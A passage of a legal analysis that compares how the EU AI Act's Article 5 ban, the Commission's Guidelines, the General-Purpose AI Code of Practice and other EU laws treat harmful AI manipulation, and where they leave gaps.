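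### One phrase, two concepts

The words "harmful manipulation" do not appear in Article 5. The European Commission uses them in headings and in a summary table, which labels Article 5(1)(a) "Harmful manipulation, and deception". The table lists deception alongside manipulation, whereas the Code treats deception as one means of manipulation.

The dates don't support the argument either. The Code's drafters published a category called "Large-scale, harmful manipulation" on 19 December 2024, nearly seven weeks before the Commission published the Guidelines, so they can't have taken the phrase from the published text. Commission staff worked on both projects, so one may have influenced the other before publication, but a shared phrase is weak evidence of that.

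The word "manipulation" also has quite different meanings in EU law. In the 2026 additions to Article 5, it means altering an image. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, large platforms must consider "intentional manipulation of their service", for example through fake accounts.

The Code's text suggests that its drafters did not want the Article 5 test, which they could have copied or cited. The final definition of harmful manipulation mentions neither significant harm nor a decision that somebody would not otherwise have taken. Appendix 1, which contains the definition, quotes Article 3(64) and (65) and refers to recital 110 of the AI Act, but doesn't cite Article 5. Recital 110 lists risks that international approaches have identified, including disinformation that threatens democratic values and human rights. That risk is much closer to the Code's concern with democratic processes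 and fundamental rights than anything in Article 5.

The Digital Services Act, whose systemic risks overlap with the Code's, may also be a closer comparison than the ban in Article 5. Large platforms must assess their effects on civic discourse and elections and then reduce the risks, and the Code's signatories have accepted the same kind of duty. The comparison is imperfect because a platform can observe what its users do and a model developer often can't.

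### A ban on systems and an assessment of models

Even if the phrase had one meaning, guidance on the ban would answer a different question. An authority enforcing the ban judges the effects of a particular system, but a signatory to the Code often can't know which decisions its model will affect, because other companies haven't yet built the products that use it.

Applying the conditions of Article 5's ban to the Code would also disrupt the Code's procedure. If the definition of harmful manipulation required significant harm to an individual, a company could conclude at the outset that its model poses no such risk and skip the tests, even though the drafters made assessing that risk compulsory.

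Even if the argument succeeded, a company that used the Guidelines to narrow its assessment could follow its own interpretation of the Code and still breach Article 55. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Code cannot discharge a provider's legal duty.

### Narrow and purposive reading

The Commission reads the Article 5 bans narrowly because they interfere with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Those reasons apply less strongly to a duty to assess, and this is the best argument for keeping the Guidelines out of the Code's definition. Testing too much wastes some money, but a company wrongly found to have breached Article 5 may lose its product and up to 7% of its turnover.

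The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls instead for purposive interpretation, which means reading a text according to its aim. Recital (i) describes this as particularly important because AI develops quickly.

Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that science can't yet assess completely. Under it, signatories should extrapolate current adoption rates and research trends when they identify systemic risks. Manipulation is already on the compulsory list, but precaution still affects which scenarios a company should consider, because Commitment 2 makes writing scenarios part of identifying a risk. For example, if a model's user numbers double every year, its developer should plan for next year's users as well as today's.

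Recital (i) also has a specific rule for doubts about Appendix 1 that refers signatories to the statutory definitions of risk and systemic risk. A specific rule usually prevails over a general one, so this rule should take priority over the general sentence about AI Office guidance. Someone defending the Guidelines could answer that both rules apply. Even then, the most relevant guidance would be on systemic risk, and the Guidelines on Article 5 would not be the obvious source.

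A signatory that is unsure what "large populations" means has to consult the statutory definitions, which are vague too and won't remove every doubt. The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* introduces a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds the definition of systemic risk unclear and partly redundant. He finds separate problems with "high-impact" and "significant impact", and asks in his title whether model providers will exploit the ambiguity.

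The practical case for using the Guidelines to interpret the Code is stronger than the textual one. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* used large-scale harmful manipulation as an example of how much the draft left to a provider's subjective judgement. Companies can fairly expect to know what they must assess before anyone fines them, and one office now enforces both sets of rules against the best-known chatbots. Broad assessments can also harm the public if they lead a developer to make its model refuse every request for a political speech. Recital (c) requires assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the risks. But these are reasons for the AI Office to explain the Code's definition. Borrowing the conditions of the Article 5 ban would give companies certainty only by applying a test that the Code doesn't set.

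Narrow guidance can have serious effects even when it isn't binding. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that ESM3, a biology model that could lower the barriers to developing bioweapons, seems to escape the duties on models with systemic risk, partly because the statute is ambiguous and partly because the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines on general-purpose AI. Those guidelines at least address the relevant provisions, but using the Guidelines on Article 5 to interpret the Code would narrow a duty they were not written to explain.

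Some of the people who negotiated the AI Act objected to a similar narrowing in March 2025. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they said that a draft of the Code made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the agreed text through a code, and named election manipulation and foreign interference among the possible dangers. A court would probably give the letter little weight because they wrote it after the Act became law. Their reasoning is still persuasive, and it applies at least as well to guidelines on a different article.

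A purposive reading can also support a narrower meaning of "distortion", as interference with people's reasoning. The Code's purpose is to assess risks, which Article 3(2) of the Act defines by the probability and severity of harm, and honest persuasion of a large population is not harmful in itself. A signatory can reach that conclusion from the Code and the Act, without relying on the Guidelines.

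### What a signatory can borrow

The Guidelines are useful to signatories as a description of how manipulation works. The Code stresses influence that people can't reasonably detect but gives no examples. The European Commission gives many in the Guidelines, including background sounds that make users anxious and interactions that distort a user's sense of time, causing impatience and dependence. An evaluator could turn these into tests, for instance by checking whether a voice model speeds up its speech when a user hesitates over a decision. The examples are relevant to the Code because the Commission separates the techniques from the ban, noting that the subliminal techniques it describes are "not necessarily prohibited" unless the other conditions hold.

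The Commission's point that a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it also applies to the Code, at least as well as it does to Article 5, because such learning usually happens while a developer trains the model. A signatory should not treat the absence of manipulative instructions as evidence of low risk, although it must still ask whether unplanned influence is "strategic".

The safeguards that the Commission expects of chatbot providers can help a signatory predict what products built on its model will look like, but the signatory can't assume that every start-up will comply. It also can't treat those safeguards as sufficient for itself, because the Commission encourages companies to follow industry standards (paragraph 95), whereas the Code's glossary defines the state of the art as going "beyond best practice".

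Even the criteria for significant harm, including duration, reversibility and the number of people affected, can help a company estimate how severe a risk is. Appendix 1.2 of the Code also lists irreversibility among the features that contribute to systemic risk. A company can use these criteria to rank its scenarios without adopting Article 5's threshold of significant harm.

The Guidelines also address the worry that testing a model for manipulation might itself breach the ban. In paragraphs 30 and 31, the European Commission explains that the AI Act does not cover research and testing before release, even if developers experiment with techniques that might look manipulative. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so a laboratory study with volunteers is much safer legally than trying a manipulative chatbot on customers without telling them.

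### What belongs only to the ban

The requirement that harm be significant for each individual should apply only under Article 5, because systemic risk depends on the total effect, even if each person suffers only slightly.

The average-person test doesn't transfer to the Code either. It requires a legal judgement, whereas the Code's evaluations depend on statistics. The glossary suggests using large enough samples and measuring statistical power to show that results are sound. Evaluators need to know how reactions vary, because a model that doesn't affect the average user may still be dangerous to a small minority.

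The exclusion of lawful persuasion is harder to classify, because a signatory may reasonably conclude that honest persuasion distorts nothing. But it can't use the exclusion to leave persuasive ability out of its tests. Some of the Commission's markers also depend on whether a practice complies with other laws. Compliance is relevant to whether somebody deserves a fine, but a developer has to consider what people could do with its model, including things that no law yet forbids.

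### How officials and scholars interpret the Code

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, studies Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Although the Code is voluntary, the study applies the usual methods of legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should keep its practical effect. It then compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations, including a checklist.

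The study's method of interpretation applies to manipulation, although its conclusions about company organisation don't. On their ordinary meaning, the Code's words cover beliefs as well as behaviour and contain no threshold of individual harm. The next step is to read those words alongside the surrounding text and related law, including Appendix 1, the statutory definition of systemic risk, recital 110 and the Digital Services Act. The Guidelines belong at this step too, as one related text among several. The purpose is to find and reduce systemic risks, and *effet utile* counts against any reading that lets a company exclude a compulsory risk by how it defines that risk. Proportionality could justify a lighter assessment where the risk is clearly low.

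Scholars are more inclined to leave such questions open. In April 2026, the Institute for Law & AI launched a commentary on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a joint project with a research centre at the University of Cambridge (*Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The contributors therefore set out the strongest arguments on each side and say when they favour one. The commentary began with Chapter V of the Act, which includes Articles 55 and 56 but not the Article 5 ban.

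Veale and Quintais (2026) are more critical in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, where they find a significant number of tensions and contradictions, some of them between the Act and the guideline documents. They focus mainly on transparency and copyright, so the finding isn't direct evidence about manipulation. But it does make it risky to assume that the Commission's texts are consistent enough for one to supply the definitions for another.

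The AI Office is best placed to settle whether "strategic distortion" includes honest mass persuasion. In March 2026, it discussed with signatories how to identify manipulation scenarios, and it already publishes answers to frequently asked questions about the rules on general-purpose models. If it published an answer to this question, that answer would be AI Office guidance, and recital (i) would commit signatories to following it.

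## Practices that neither text reaches

A manipulative practice can fall outside the Article 5 ban and the Code for different reasons. Other EU law covers some of these practices, but often only if the manipulator is selling something or the messages spread on a very large platform.

| Practice | Why the Article 5 ban doesn't apply | Why the Code's definition doesn't apply | Main EU law that may apply |
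|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses for a few thousand people | No significant harm | No large population | Consumer law |
| Manipulation with a small model, without provable significant harm | No significant harm | The model carries no systemic risk | Data protection and consumer law |
| Accidental falsehoods despite adequate safeguards | No prohibited technique | No strategic distortion | Data protection and consumer law |
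| Manipulation for military or national security purposes | The AI Act excludes it | Only models on the market are covered | Duties of large platforms |
| One private person manipulating another | The AI Act excludes purely personal use | No large population or high-stakes decision-maker | Very little |

### Small losses in a mid-sized group

A gym chain's chatbot falsely tells 8,000 members that a discount ends tonight, and each pays EUR 15 for an extra they would otherwise have refused. The technique is deceptive and changes people's decisions, but losing EUR 15 is not significant harm, and misleading 8,000 gym members has no systemic effects.

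The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers this case. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes false claims that an offer is about to end, so an authority need not show how the average consumer would react. A 2020 directive on representative actions also lets consumer organisations claim compensation for all the members in a single case.

Consumer law no longer helps if nobody is selling anything. Before a local referendum, a campaign group might use the same kind of chatbot to falsely tell 8,000 residents that a wind farm will make their homes unsellable. The EU regulation on political advertising covers local referendums. According to the European Commission, it requires advertisers to disclose how they target people, including any use of AI. For online advertisements, it also prohibits profiling based on sensitive data and targeting people at least a year under voting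 age. But these rules cover who pays for a message and who sees it, not whether it is true. A private conversation with a chatbot also may not count as advertising.

Data protection law is broader in one respect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using personal data in unfair or misleading ways, and it restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling for political targeting could have such an effect without causing significant harm under the AI Act. The GDPR would therefore matter if the group had profiled the residents, but the group could tell everyone the same lie without profiling anyone.

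Article 50 of the AI Act requires the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI. It also requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-generated texts about matters of public interest, but a text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The group can therefore avoid the label if its staff check the false story and publish it as an article. Any remaining protection would have to come from national election law.

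### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a directly applicable regulation. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

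The proposal would close a gap in the Digital Services Act. Article 25 of that act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, but it does not apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. It also binds only online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public, so it normally excludes stand-alone chatbots. Article 10 of the proposal would extend a similar prohibition to every trader with an online interface. Whether an "interface" includes a chatbot's replies as well as its buttons and menus is less clear. The words "operating online interfaces" could support the broader reading, and Parliament and the Council should clarify this.

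The proposal would also ban ten deceptive designs outright, such as fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. The Commission could add to this list without new legislation. In cross-border cases, it could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

A clarification may be the most useful change for companion apps. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. Authorities already interpret the current directive this way. An app that invents a crisis to stop its user from logging off could therefore breach consumer law even if it sells nothing at that moment and causes no significant harm.

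The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also make "addictive design" a legal category. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act on children's safety online are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions.

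However, companies would mostly only have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered switching such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, compares the off switch to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves, and worries that companies could use it as a defence against a charge of manipulation. That worry seems justified for companion apps, because the people who most need the switch may be the least willing to use it.

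The rules on advertising are also weaker than some had hoped. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek argues that advertising gives chatbots the same incentives that degraded social media. OpenAI decided in January 2026 to introduce advertising on ChatGPT, which more than 100 million Europeans use, many of them for emotional support. Goutbeek wanted the Digital Fairness Act to address these incentives directly. The proposal bans advertising based on profiling if it uses sensitive data or if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the relevant article omits a more general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment had favoured.

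The proposal would still leave the wind-farm campaign outside consumer law. In May, the DSA Observatory (2026) had suggested widening the law to "digital commercial practices", a term meant to cover all the influences people encounter online as citizens and consumers. The Commission kept to practices between businesses and consumers, which is understandable because a law against unfair selling is poorly suited to judging political arguments.

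### Systems built on smaller models

A start-up could build a news companion on a small, freely available model and train it to make its 300,000 users despise the courts. The users are arguably a large population, but the model falls outside the systemic-risk rules, so its developer has no duty under Article 55. Article 5 does bind the start-up, but an authority would have to show that contempt for the courts had caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

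This gap comes from the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* considers three readings of "specific". Under the strictest, a whole category of risk must be unique to advanced models, and hardly any would qualify, since older models can also produce disinformation, for example. Under the loosest, a risk qualifies if it comes from any capability that advanced models have, even generating text, which would include almost every risk. The paper adopts, with reservations, a middle reading, under which a risk qualifies only if advanced models make it significantly greater than less advanced ones do.

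On that reading, a dangerous model can leave the systemic-risk class just because better models have appeared. This is a particular problem for manipulation because special training can make a model more persuasive, so a small model built for propaganda might do more damage than a much larger one built for programming.

Other laws only partly cover the news companion. If it infers users' political opinions, the GDPR generally requires the users' explicit consent. If the start-up intends it to influence an election, it counts as high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. The European Partnership for Democracy objects that such an intention is hard to prove when a system has many uses. The high-risk category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

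### Accidental falsehoods

A chatbot that invents a polling station's closing time can stop someone from voting as effectively as a deliberate lie can. Under paragraph 73 of the Guidelines, such mistakes usually fall outside the Article 5 ban, except in sensitive settings such as elections. It is unclear whether a general chatbot counts as operating in such a setting whenever a user asks about voting.

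An accidental distortion is not "strategic" under the Code. The Code lists hallucination as a model tendency that can give rise to systemic risk, but the "specific" requirement is hard to meet here too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* cites a study in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 40% of cases and GPT-4 in 29%. If newer models make fewer mistakes, the risk is hardly specific to them. The best counterargument is that newer models' mistakes are more convincing, so people may be more likely to act on them.

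Several other laws don't depend on intention. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, which is relevant to cases like that of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to the murder of children. A shop whose chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds may breach consumer law. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective chatbot can claim compensation from its manufacturer. None of these laws helps a voter who misses an election because a chatbot gave the wrong closing time for the polls.

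### Military and national security uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. An intelligence agency could therefore use a chatbot to deceive members of a terrorist group without breaching Article 5.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells the same system to an intelligence agency and to the police must comply with the AI Act, because law enforcement is not excluded. The Court of Justice understands national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. A ministry's campaign for an unpopular pension reform would not fall under that definition. The Court has also held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security.

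The European Commission does not discuss whether a foreign government could benefit from the exclusion. The better view is that it could not, because the exclusion exists to protect the member states' responsibility for their own security. Read literally, though, the exclusion might cover a firm in the EU that runs an influence campaign for another country's military.

A signatory that sells a general-purpose model must still consider how foreign armed forces might use it to influence voters. The Code does not cover models that a state builds for itself and never places on the market. If a campaign using such a model runs on a very large platform, the platform's duties under the Digital Services Act still apply, whoever runs the campaign.

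### Purely personal use

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write messages that slowly convince his partner that her friends are mocking her. He is not acting professionally, so the AI Act's duties on deployers don't apply to him. The Code doesn't cover manipulation aimed at one private individual. Consumer law applies only to traders, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activities.

The European Commission says a crime can never be purely personal, even if the offender gains nothing financially. A breach of consumer, data protection or administrative law can be. Whether the AI Act covers the man could therefore depend on whether his country treats psychological abuse by a partner as a crime, which is an odd result for a regulation meant to apply uniformly across the EU.

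Article 2(10) doesn't mention crime, and abusing one's partner is highly personal conduct. The Commission's reading makes more sense for somebody who uses a chatbot to incite violence against strangers, or who commits a single fraud and claims it was a private act. Fraud that brings in regular income would be a professional activity even without that reading.

The exclusion protects only the user, so the chatbot's provider must still guard against reasonably foreseeable uses that Article 5 would prohibit. In practice, the partner's best protection is probably national criminal and family law.

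### Elections and public debate on large platforms

The closest match in other EU law to the Code's definition of harmful manipulation is in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks in four areas: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, civic discourse and public security; and health, minors and gender-based violence. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Harmful manipulation overlaps with these areas, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* identifies several differences between the two systems.

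| | Digital Services Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Signatories with models in the systemic-risk class |
| Effect to look for | Any negative effect on elections or civic discourse | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs |
| Impact on the EU market | Not required | Required by the AI Act's definition of systemic risk |
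| How the risk spreads | Among the users of a service | Through products built on a model |

The Digital Services Act, unlike the Code, covers harm to elections even when no manipulation is involved. If a platform's AI assistant accidentally gives millions of people the wrong election date, for example, the platform must deal with the risk. The Code covers cases that the Digital Services Act does not, such as a forged briefing emailed to a central banker, or private conversations in thousands of apps too small to count as very large platforms.

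Whether anyone has to assess the risk of a campaign like the wind-farm one depends on where people encounter the message. A large social network has to consider such campaigns in its risk assessment, but nobody has to when residents hear the false story from a chatbot on the group's own website.

### When a chatbot counts as a search engine

Some chatbots now search the web and summarise what they find, so they resemble search engines. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, published in June 2026, reported that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT Search as a very large platform or search engine. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to elections and civic discourse, and to pay for independent audits.

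Designation under the Digital Services Act could also reduce OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. Recital 118 says that when a model is embedded in a designated service, the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act should be presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. A company might argue that the election risk assessment it carries out as a search engine provider replaces the assessment of harmful manipulation.

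That argument should succeed only in part. The presumption covers models *embedded in* the designated service, so a developer that also sells its model to other companies still has to assess what those companies could do with it. The presumption also does not affect the Article 5 ban. If the Commission designated only the search function, long private conversations that never involve a web search might remain outside the Digital Services Act.

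*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* accepts the presumption only if companies assess the risks of the platform and the model together. Companies would have to examine how AI changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which new risks arise from combining them. For example, testing the model behind Bing's chatbot on its own would not show how the model's mistakes affect people who see them as search results.

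### Are the gaps deliberate?

Some of these gaps are clearly deliberate. The legislature wrote the exclusions for national security and personal use into the AI Act, and recital 29 protects common and legitimate practices such as advertising. The requirement of significant harm is also a choice. Without it, authorities might have to decide which political messages distort people's opinions even when nobody has suffered an identifiable injury. Governments have an interest in the answer, which is a good reason to keep the ban narrow. Member states also disagree about platforms' responsibility for political speech, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* gives this as the reason the Digital Services Act contains so little detailed guidance on elections.

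Critics reply that these choices leave collective harm without a remedy. A distorted referendum affects a whole community, but no resident has a loss large enough for Article 5. The European Partnership for Democracy argues that the AI Act names democracy among its main aims but defines its categories so narrowly that most election-related systems escape them. The Digital Services Act does not fully solve the problem either. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) finds that the Digital Services Act has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against advertising harms work.

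The free-expression argument is much stronger against a wider ban than against wider duties to assess risks, because a ban could silence honest campaigners who fear a fine.

### Proposals for reform

The 2026 Omnibus showed that the legislature can add to Article 5 fairly quickly. During the negotiations, Spain proposed a new prohibited AI system, and Belgium supported the aim as long as it did not delay the rest of the package, according to comments collected by the Council of the EU. But the bans added that year concern intimate images and child abuse material. Most current reform proposals on manipulation concern the guidance, the definition of systemic risk or the Code, rather than the wording of Article 5's ban on manipulation.

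The Future of Privacy Forum calls for further guidelines on how the manipulation bans relate to the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. Such guidelines would help companies whose chatbots fall under all three, but would not extend the bans to practices now outside their scope.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh propose the most far-reaching changes. They would no longer limit systemic risk to the most advanced models or require an impact on the EU market. In the meantime, they want guidelines or a new recital to state that this impact need not be purely economic. Risk assessments would also have to address collective harms explicitly. The legislature could still exempt small companies or models below a computing threshold, but openly as a policy choice, not because it assumes their models cannot cause systemic risk.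 Separating exemptions from the definition of systemic risk is sensible, but it would help with the news companion only if the new thresholds were low enough to include its model.

The European Partnership for Democracy wants to use the review of the Code under Article 56(8) to name specific threats under harmful manipulation and to add "civic discourse and electoral processes" as a separate risk, as in the Digital Services Act. A separate category could cover accidental falsehoods about elections without treating them as strategic.

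Some of the safeguards the organisation proposes are riskier. Restricting deepfakes and extreme personalisation during elections would hinder deceptive campaigns, but a broad restriction could also stop a small party from using AI to explain its programme to different groups of voters. The organisation also argues that a voluntary code cannot replace binding law, since companies can decline to sign.
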